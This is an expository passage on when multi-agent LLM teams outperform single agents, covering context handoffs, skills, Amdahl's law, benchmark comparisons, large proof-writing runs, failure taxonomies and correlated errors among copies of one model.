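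The agents in MAKER that choose moves all have the same job. By the simulation argument, one could equally describe them as a single agent whose software clears its context after every move. The system has no separate planners, coders or testers, and gets its reliability from fresh contexts, voting and rejecting some outputs.

### Which tasks can be cut this small

The Tower of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. Anyone who knows the standard solution can work out the next move from the current position and the last move, so the handoff is short but complete. Each position also has exactly one correct next move, which makes votes easy to compare, and the plan is known in advance. A few lines of ordinary code can print all million moves, so nobody needs a language model to solve the puzzle, but it is a useful test of reliability.

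Building the booking page has none of these advantages. Two coders can write different forms that both work, so their votes would never match, and somebody would have to judge the forms or run them. A decision in step 3 about how to store times can break the calendar in step 40, so a later agent may need to know about almost any earlier decision. The agents aren't given a correct plan either, and if the planner misunderstands the club's request, the page will be wrong even if every step is carried out perfectly.

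Some parts of a larger task do resemble the puzzle. Converting 5,000 old membership records to a new format, for example, involves many small steps with clear right answers, and no record depends on the others. A developer could give each record a fresh context and leave the design of the page to one agent.

### What a handoff loses

When steps depend on one another, each new context needs an account of the earlier work, usually a summary that leaves some details out. If each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving a given rule, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten handoffs. These losses compound just as errors do, and a checker working from the same incomplete summary will miss them.

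Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, based its early case against multi-agent systems on this problem. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with the company's co-founder Walden Yan, gives the example of two subagents building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One makes the background, with its green pipes, and the other makes the bird. Because each has only the lead agent's description of its own part, the first may produce something like Super Mario's world and the second a bird from a completely different game.

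The first remedy is to give every subagent everything the lead has seen, including the files it opened and the answers it received. Yan argued that this still fails when subagents work at the same time, because each makes small decisions that nobody asked for, about style or which existing code to use, and cannot see the decisions the others are making. In the tennis club's case, one agent might identify members by email address and another by membership number, so their parts would work separately but fail when combined.

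Yan's second remedy was to have agents work one after another, each with a full record of the earlier work. This prevents many of the conflicts, but on a long task the record grows longer than the model can use, which was the original reason for starting a new context. Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the information that later steps would need. Yan admitted that this took a lot of work but thought it worthwhile for Cognition because the company aims to handle ever harder engineering tasks.

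A developer has to trade completeness against clutter. A short handoff gives the next agent a clean context but may omit a detail it needs, while a full handoff carries over earlier drafts and mistakes. The trade is easiest when the subagent has a narrow question to answer. Yan pointed out that Claude Code and a similar program, OpenCode, mostly used subagents that read files and reported back without making decisions. A subagent that opens 200 files to find where the club's code stores payments can return one file name, which keeps the other 199 files out of the lead's context. Even then, two subagents can return conflicting reports, and the lead has to resolve the conflict without having seen the files.

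Neubig makes a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, drawing on work on OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. The essay dates from when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were recent models. Its example is CodeR, which uses one model for five roles: a manager, an agent that reproduces the reported bug, one that finds the faulty files, an editor and a verifier. If the agent that finds the files passes on only a summary, the editor may lack useful details. Neubig also objects to the fixed structure. The verifier might benefit from searching the files before approving a repair, but the search tools belong to another agent. Each extra agent also adds a prompt, and sometimes code, for people to maintain.

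Neubig accepts two reasons for using separate agents that are unrelated to context length. One agent may have access to privileged information, or the agents may act for different people. Neither reason applies to a planner, coder and tester that all work for the same tennis club.

Developers can reduce what a handoff loses without sending everything. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports advice from Clement Pang, who spent six months building a system for running many agents. Pang keeps the specification in a shared place outside any agent's context, where all of them can read, search and edit it. The rule about juniors could then be lost in only one handoff, from the club's request to the specification. Pang also lets long-running agents hand over to new ones. The two agents exchange what they know before the old one stops. Unlike a one-way summary, this exchange lets the new agent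 ask about something the old one left out.

### Folding subagents into one agent with skills

Neubig preferred a single agent with a few general tools and all the instructions in one long prompt. He noted that long prompts are expensive and that irrelevant instructions can distract the model. He suggested, as a possible improvement, fetching instructions only when they are relevant.

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025). At first the agent sees only a short description of each skill, and the software loads the full instructions and any other files in the skill's folder when the agent needs them. Tool search likewise loads tool definitions only when the agent needs them.

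Suppose a shop's customer service agent has 20 procedures, each 3,000 tokens long, and a customer's problem involves two of them.

| Design | Instructions in the context | Sees the whole conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with everything | 60,000 tokens | Yes |
| A subagent for each procedure | 3,000 tokens in each of two subagents | No, only what the lead passes on |
| One agent with skills (50-token descriptions) | 7,000 tokens | Yes |

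The agent with skills avoids most of the clutter and does not need a handoff. However, it must recognise when a skill applies, and the text it loads usually stays in the conversation, so a job that needs all 20 procedures would end up with nearly the same context as the single long prompt.

In October 2026 Anthropic advised many of its business customers to move to this design. *Building agents* (Sarkis, 2026) describes companies in which every team builds a subagent for its own product and a central team adds a lead agent on top. The agents end up copying the company's organisation chart, as Conway's law predicts: organisations design systems that mirror their own lines of communication. A developer can therefore learn very little from this division of labour about what a model needs.

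Sarkis lists five problems with these systems:

- Agents lose details as they pass information back and forth.
- Companies accumulate hundreds of overlapping subagents that nobody in particular owns.
- Every team adds a sentence to the system prompt until the rules contradict one another, which Sarkis calls "the Frankenprompt".
- Each team tests its own subtask, and nobody looks after the tests as a whole.
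- Each extra layer makes the customer wait longer.

Only the first and last of these come from having separate agents. Twenty teams could also write 20 overlapping skills, and the contradictory system prompt comes from shared instructions, which a single agent also has. A company might solve much of the problem while keeping its subagents by giving one group responsibility for the prompts and tests.

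When Anthropic compared designs at several companies, a single agent with skills frequently did better work than either a team of subagents or one huge prompt, and it often responded faster and cost less. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents and struggled to make them sound like the same brand. Another found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its team. Sarkis also describes proposed designs with a classifier, a fixed chain of reasoning steps, separate branches for different types of customer and a lead agent above them all. The usual feedback was that one clear system prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm limits on the output would meet most of the need.

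These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled benchmark tests. Sarkis does not name the customers and gives no figures except the doubled speed. A company that merges its subagents also rewrites their instructions and removes duplicate tools, so some of the improvement may come from those changes. Xu and colleagues found something similar with their automatically designed workflows, where simplifying the plan saved more money than removing the separate agents. Cornelißen points out that the article is partly advertising, since it promotes Anthropic's migration tools. Still, the advice is a little more credible because it should lead many customers to buy fewer tokens.

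Merging agents can also remove useful checks. Cornelißen describes an example from Anthropic's article in which a support agent became faster after the merger but began to answer a question about a delivery date without looking the date up. The earlier system had in effect forced a lookup by sending that question to a shipping specialist. A developer could restore the check with a software rule that requires a lookup before any answer about delivery, but would first have to notice that the check was gone.

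For this reason Anthropic recommends testing before merging subagents. In Cornelißen's summary of the procedure, developers start with about ten sample tasks that have known good answers. They first merge the subagents that wait for one another or use the same data, and after each merger they check which individual tasks now fail as well as the total score. Developers should run every task more than once, because in one of Anthropic's examples a new fault appeared in only one of two runs.

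### When Anthropic keeps subagents

Sarkis would keep subagents in three cases. The first is when a single agent performs measurably worse because its context has filled up. The second is when several tasks can run at the same time in fresh contexts that nobody needs afterwards. The third is when a single agent has trouble choosing the right tools or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

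All three concern what is in the context, so the rule Cornelißen reports is to divide work by context and not by subject. Work divides well into independent lines of research, components with a clear interface, and a check of the result that is deliberately done without background knowledge. The shop would therefore drop its separate agents for invoices, shipping and returns, since one customer's complaint often involves all three. It would keep a subagent that reads two years of the customer's messages to find one promise.

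Under this rule, the planner and coder on the tennis club's team are good candidates for a merger. They share nearly all their context, because the coder needs the club's request and the reasons behind the specification. The tester can do much of its job with only the specification and the finished page, so it is better suited to a separate context.

### Separate contexts on larger projects

Cognition changed its position in 2026. In March, its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that one Devin could split a large task among several others. Each works on its own virtual machine and tests its own changes, and the main Devin resolves conflicts and combines the results. In April, Cognition (2026) wrote that "the landscape is different" from ten months earlier and that it now used a few specific multi-agent arrangements. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that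 Cognition still lets only one agent write at a time, though several can contribute ideas and criticism. This restriction addresses the problem in the Flappy Bird example, because the agent that makes the small decisions also sees the earlier ones.

OpenHands has also published evidence for teams in a guest article on its blog, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026). The article describes CAID, a system from a paper by Geng and Neubig. A manager agent works out which parts of a software project depend on which others, gives each part to an engineer agent with its own copy of the project's files, and merges the finished parts. The agents run tests along the way. CAID scored 14.3 percentage points higher than a single agent on Commit0, where agents write Python libraries from scratch, and 26.7 points higher on PaperBench, where they reproduce the results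 of research papers. It did better with each of three models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 2.5.

Geng also let the single agent run for more iterations, to see whether the team did better only because it did more work. After a while the single agent stopped improving, and it reopened earlier decisions and broke working code. One would expect this from an agent whose context has filled with old drafts and mistakes, but it does not prove that the context was the cause.

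Unlike the single agent, CAID has an explicit plan, fresh contexts, separate copies of the files and a merge procedure. Performance dropped sharply when Geng let the engineers edit the same files, but they still had separate contexts, so that test does not measure the effect of separating them. A comparison with one agent that followed the same plan and cleared its context after each part would show how much the team itself adds. Job titles explain little of the gain, because the engineers differ only in the part they are building. Commit0 and PaperBench tasks take hours and have dozens of parts, unlike the short questions on which single agents usually matched teams.

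The newest results suggest that strong models can do more of this management themselves. *Freehand* (Luo, 2026) tested a harness that gives a model a command line and control of its own memory, and lets it make almost every other decision. Ordinary harnesses fix many of these decisions in advance, including when to summarise a long record. Across five kinds of work and three families of leading models, the Freehand harness beat the model maker's own harness in all 11 comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points and at 49% lower cost. With cheaper, weaker models, the makers' harnesses did better.

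Luo compared harnesses rather than comparing teams with single agents, so the results bear only indirectly on subagents. They do fit with Cornelißen's report that Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models. If a strong model can select what to keep and what to drop, a developer has less reason to fix the boundaries between contexts in advance. Setting them by hand makes more sense if the tennis club's team runs on a small, cheap model.

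## Working in parallel and the cost of coordination

A single agent mostly does one thing after another, however well it manages its context. Several agents can finish the tennis club's page sooner by working at the same time, and they don't need different roles to do so.

Dividing work by role can slow it down. A planner, a coder and a tester working on one page mostly take turns, because the coder needs the specification and the tester needs the page. They can all be busy at once only if there are several pages. Suppose each page takes 10 minutes to plan, 40 to code and 10 to test. Three agents that each do the whole job finish a page every 20 minutes on average. A planner, a coder and a tester finish one every 40 minutes, because the only coder needs that long for each page. Adding three more coders would bring the team up to a page every 10 minutes, the same rate as six all-purpose agents.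 Human specialists can make up for the waiting by being faster at their own step, but copies of one model start out equally fast at any given step.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much time a job can save by running on several processors, and the same reasoning applies to agents. Let *f* be the share of the work that can run in parallel and *N* the number of agents. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole job, the part that must run in sequence still takes 1 − *f*, while the rest takes *f*/*N*. The speed-up is therefore

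*S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)*

With ten agents, the job runs 5.3 times as fast if *f* is 0.9, but only 1.8 times as fast if *f* is 0.5.

| Share that can run in parallel | 3 agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3.0 | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Whether 90% or 99% of the work can be done in parallel hardly matters for small teams, but it matters a great deal for very large ones. A thousand agents are little faster than a hundred unless almost all of the work can be done in parallel.

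The formula leaves out the time that agents spend coordinating. Ten agents that all talk to one another form 45 pairs. If nine of them talk only to the tenth, there are just nine pairs, but the whole team may have to wait for that one agent. If each agent after the first adds 1% of the time a lone agent would need for the job, and *f* is 0.9, the speed-up peaks at about 3.6 with nine or ten agents and falls to 3.0 with twenty.

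*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point for tokens. As teams grew to about eight agents, each agent used fewer tokens, but in larger teams each used more. A team's total can rise even while tokens per agent fall, so a team of eight does not necessarily use the fewest tokens overall.

### Speed-ups in teams of up to five

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on single-model teams of one to five agents. The teams ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 and wrote a library of mathematical functions, a program that analyses sales data, or a program that draws SVG images (pictures described in text). Each job consisted of 20 small functions, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another.

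| Structure of the 20 subtasks | *f* | Amdahl speed-up for five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2, the other 18 independent | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Chain of 10, the other 10 independent | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Chain of 16, the other 4 independent | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, each agent received a fixed list of subtasks before the start. As predicted, the teams gained most on the highly parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones. The typical speed-up on the highly parallel jobs, across all team sizes, was 2.2, significantly below the law's upper limit. Most of the shortfall came from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams, while Claude's teams did not fall significantly short.

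Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else happens during the serial part of a job, so these jobs can sometimes exceed the speedup it predicts. If ten functions form a chain and ten others are independent, one agent can work through the chain while a second does the rest. That would double the speed if all the functions took equally long, whereas the law predicts a speedup of only 1.33 times for two agents.

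In the second experiment, the agents had to choose their own subtasks and discuss them with one another. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished files, or started on a function before the functions it depended on existed. In one run, three copies of Gemini all claimed the first function, which formats numbers for a drawing. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

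Agents with nothing to do also kept using tokens. In one run with Gemini, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of them were congratulations to the agent still working. A copy of Claude reported in the same words for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked. On serial jobs, even teams with fixed assignments used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, with a speed-up of 1.13 times.

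Fixed assignments had one disadvantage. When an agent was slow, no other agent could take over its work, so the average agent waited longer for the slowest one (a median of 2.6 seconds per round, compared with 1.4 in the self-organising teams). The difference was small here because the functions were small. On a large project, one stuck agent could hold up the others for hours.

The results probably make the self-organising teams look better than they were, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and left out those that never finished. All 91 repeats involved self-organising teams. But the teams with fixed assignments had an advantage that few real teams have, because ordinary code divided their work using a complete and correct list of which functions depended on which. The experiment therefore shows the value of a good division of labour, but not that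 a lead agent would find one.

### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured success rates instead of speed. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the centralised teams, a lead agent divided the work and combined the results. In the decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. The hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct contact between the other agents. In the independent teams, the agents had no contact, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

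| Benchmark | One agent | Team with a lead | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on many websites) | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
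| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Average | 45.5% | 44.0% | about 38% |

Using a team with a lead improved performance on the finance tasks by 80.8% in relative terms, and every kind of team did well on them. In one example, one agent researched regulation and news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and the lead combined their findings. A single agent had to do this research in sequence and didn't get far into any part of it. The team divided the work by topic, but three agents with identical instructions could have divided it the same way.

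Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which changes the situation for the next. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team split the same task among three agents, with one researching the recipe, one checking the inventory and one crafting. Only the third was necessary, since looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. All four kinds of team had success rates 39% to 70% lower than the single agent's. Using a planner, a coder and a tester to change the colour of one button on the booking page would be similarly unhelpful.

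Teams whose agents debated as equals scored highest on office tasks (66.4%) and web browsing (34.7%), though the gains were small. No kind of team repaired software better than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the team with a lead 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3, so with equal budgets the teams' turns would have to be much shorter. But the single agent reportedly had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the team with a lead. Their overall success rates were nearly the same, so that ratio makes sense only if the team used about three times as many tokens. As in some of Tran and Kiela's tests, the systems probably had equal token limits but used different amounts.

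The number of turns rose roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little of it for reasoning. But in a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how far one agent's errors spread through a team. Their measure, which they call error amplification, is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for a team with a lead, 5.1 for a hybrid team, 7.8 for a decentralised team and 17.2 for an independent one. They attribute the differences to the checks in each design. A lead can compare reports before using them, and debaters can challenge one another, but nobody reads the outputs of independent agents before the software joins them.

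The figure of 17.2 comes from the tokens in the records of each run and reflects extra work caused by failures of coordination, not a 17-fold increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3, and amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination.

A lead also helped with some kinds of error more than others. In 8.3% of cases, agents in teams with a lead forgot or left out something established earlier, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% of cases for single agents. This is surprising, since handoffs lose information, and suggests that a lead can sometimes restore what a subagent missed. Coordination errors, such as two agents misunderstanding each other, occurred in 1.8% of cases in teams with a lead and 12.4% in the hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

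Kim and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because an agent that rarely fails leaves a team little to improve, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. There are only six benchmarks, and the effect corresponding to this rule is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The effect that remains significant shows only that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. The Terminal-Bench results don't fit the rule well either, because a team with a lead did worse than the single agent even though the single agent's success rate was far below 45%.

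Their formula picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. It did much worse at predicting success rates on a benchmark that was not used to fit it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. If the 45% rule holds, teams would now be inadvisable for many more tasks, since the strongest models of late 2026 solve nearly all of SWE-bench.

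### Fifty web applications

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested a job much like the tennis club's. For *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), it had two recent models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, build 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, and each of these eight setups built every application once. Other agents then clicked through the finished applications to test them, and the score is the average share of these tests that passed.

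In each team, a lead agent could use up to five subagents at a time. Its only extra instruction was to split the work into independent parts, hand them out, combine the results and check them. Vals AI gave the subagents no job titles.

| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Change in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12.4 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 11.9 min | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) |
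| Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38.4 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 27.6 min | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) |
| Opus, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20.3 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 26.6 min | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 74.7 min | 93.2%, $122, 174.1 min | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) |

The costs are averages per application and the times are medians. Only the gain for Sol at medium effort is statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for the four comparisons. The other three intervals include zero, but they are wide, and the team's effect on Opus at maximum effort might have been anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of eight.

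Sol's developer could also have spent the money on more reasoning. Compared with one agent at medium effort, the team scored 7.3 points higher, cost $1.85 more and took no longer. Raising the single agent's effort to maximum added 11.4 points, cost $3.60 more and took three times as long. The team gained slightly more per extra dollar (about four points against three), but maximum effort produced a better application. Changing the model was better than either option. One copy of Opus at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, slightly more than Sol's best team at less than half the price.

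The comparison shows what each of a developer's options costs, but not at equal budgets, since nobody tried a single Sol agent at exactly $3.07. For Opus, neither a team nor more effort made a significant difference, probably in part because a single agent already passed nine in ten tests.

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Most of the extra money went on subagents rereading their own contexts. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Reusing stored computation is heavily discounted, but reading this many tokens still adds substantially to the bill.

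The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. At maximum effort, this made the work 1.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, five agents would achieve that speed-up if only about a third of the work could run in parallel. Opus's lead divided the work by function, much like the tennis club's planner, coder and tester. It usually began with a written agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Its teams were slower than one agent at both levels of effort. Vals AI didn't vary the organisation separately from the model, so the cause could be the waves, the extra testing or something else about Opus.

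### A thousand agents and one theorem

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a much larger team with a task that divides unusually well. In 28.7 hours, 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean.

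Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. According to its *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August and produced 29,511 theorems, each building on others. Early attempts had failed because, as DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains, the agents lost track of which results depended on which and did the same work twice. Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University, solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it had been split into, so agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Anthropic adds that the platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made checking faster, and described each statement in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it.

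| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh of that |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph | A lead agent and a general database |
| Human direction | Occasional, from a researcher | None during the run |

For the November run, Martin and colleagues gave the team 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. They also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 results proved in the earlier run. They told one agent, the lead, to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the other 999, the helpers, to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a command line, a file editor and Lean. The agents used the shared database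 to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, and they submitted proofs to a shared file store, where a program checked them.

A lead could not have managed 999 helpers by conversation alone. At one minute per helper, a single round of instructions would have taken almost 17 hours. The database let helpers see what others had done without asking, and it could handle many of them claiming tasks at once.

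The division of labour was extreme, but none of the helpers was a specialist. The proof draws on several branches of mathematics, and a human project would probably have given each branch to people who had spent years on it. The 999 helpers had the same model, tools and general instructions, and differed in which statement they were working on and what they had read so far. The September team had no dedicated reviewers either. Its agents wrote statements, checked one another's and proved them, and they caught several false statements before anyone tried to prove them.

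Lean makes this kind of division easier than it would be for most work, because a formal statement specifies a task completely and exactly, which the specification of a booking page never does. A helper can use a result without knowing how another helper proved it, and Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

The November run was about nine times as fast as the earlier one, but the number of agents is only one possible reason. The model was newer, the tools were different, and the team started with a list of milestones and 47 finished results. These differences could also explain why it used a third of the tokens. Neither run had a single-agent control, and running one would hardly be practical. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 230 days to write two billion tokens. Nobody knows whether a single agent would have needed more or fewer tokens than the team. Runs with 10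 or 100 agents on the same 60 statements would show how much each increase in team size contributed. Martin and colleagues ran teams of 100 on one shared machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of them because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### Planners, workers and judges

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, gave its agents different roles after a team of equals had failed. In its experiments, which Fortune (2026) reported in January, hundreds of agents worked on a single software project. In the first version, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock stopped two agents from changing the file at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

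Removing the lock made the system more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. Unlike Cursor's agents, which had to decide what needed doing, Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organising teams had a ready-made list of tasks, but they also had trouble choosing.

Cursor then divided the agents into three roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start further planners for specific areas. Each worker took one task and finished it without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Agents organised this way spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. Another team spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one framework to another.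 That work passed the early automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

Planners decide what to do next, and workers do it. This division doesn't depend on planners knowing anything about programming that workers don't. Cursor also tried an "integrator" role to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it held up the work more than it helped and workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

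Lin's account is weaker evidence than a controlled test. It gives no success rate for the same project under each design, and a million lines of code measures activity rather than success. Lin also reports that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software, so better prompts may account for some of the improvement. The final system also mixes models. Cursor now chooses a model for each role, having found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for coding.

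Anthropic's experience also favours a clear hierarchy. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers. The difficulty may be even greater when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found that groups got worse results this way than when one agent served everyone.

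### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. They worked out the types by studying 150 records of runs closely with human experts, who agreed well on how to classify them, and then applied the scheme to more than 1,600 records. The types fall into three groups:

- **System design** accounts for 44.2% of the failures. An example in the tennis club's team would be a planner whose instructions never mention who decides that the page is finished.
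- **Misalignment between agents** accounts for 32.3%. The coder might ignore the tester's report, or the planner might keep the rule about juniors to itself.
- **Checking the result** accounts for 23.5%. The tester might confirm that the page opens and never try to book a court.

Only the failures in the middle group require more than one agent. A lone agent can also stop too early or check its work badly, so not all of these failures can be blamed on teamwork. The percentages cover only what went wrong in teams and don't measure how many tasks a single agent would have completed. The frameworks also date from a period when models were much weaker, so the proportions may have changed.

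Assigning job titles alone would fix few of these faults. A team with a tester can still fail because the tester's checks are too shallow, and a coder that ignores reports may not pay more attention when they come from a "senior reviewer".

Later work suggests that a team's structure affects which failures are likely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same scheme to agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, a chain of agents reached a confident estimate because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's estimates and abandoned a correct minority view under pressure to agree. The paper concludes that a developer could predict how a team is likely to fail from its design, but it bases this on only a few cases.

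## How often copies of one model make the same mistake

Agents that question one another can still agree on a wrong answer, and copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the tennis club's coder doesn't account for the clocks changing in spring, a second copy may well make the same error. A second copy is less useful the more often this happens.

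### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two agents each err with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*. At *r* = 0, an error by one agent makes an error by the other no more likely. At *r* = 1, they always err together. The probability that both err is

*p² + r·p(1 − p)*

The first term is the chance that two independent errors coincide, and the second is the extra chance due to correlation. If *p* is 10%, both agents err 1% of the time when *r* is 0 and 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. So an independent second agent avoids 90% of the first one's errors, but one with a correlation of 0.5 avoids only 45%.

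Two agents can both be wrong and give different answers. If one shows a booking an hour early and the other an hour late, the disagreement reveals a problem. Matching wrong answers are worse, because comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Correlation also limits what a developer gains from more than two opinions. If *n* estimates are equally good and every pair has correlation *r*, their average is only as good as the average of

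*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent estimates. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on combining models that handle both images and text, credits this formula to Kish (1965). Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 carry the information of about 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation | 2 votes | 5 votes | 30 votes | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 30 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4 |
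| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough approximation for majority votes, which also depend on how the errors are spread across the questions.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the output most of them give. This makes the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently.

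*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

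Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding rather than to the specification.

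### Why independent work fails together

People who never speak to one another can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into mathematics. Let *θ(x)* be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If one picks two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability *θ(x)²*. Let *p* be the average of *θ(x)* over all inputs. By the definition of variance, the average of the square is

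*P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)*

The probability that both programs fail is therefore *p²* plus the variance in difficulty, Var(*θ*). They fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Comparing this probability with the earlier formula gives the correlation as *r* = Var(*θ*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

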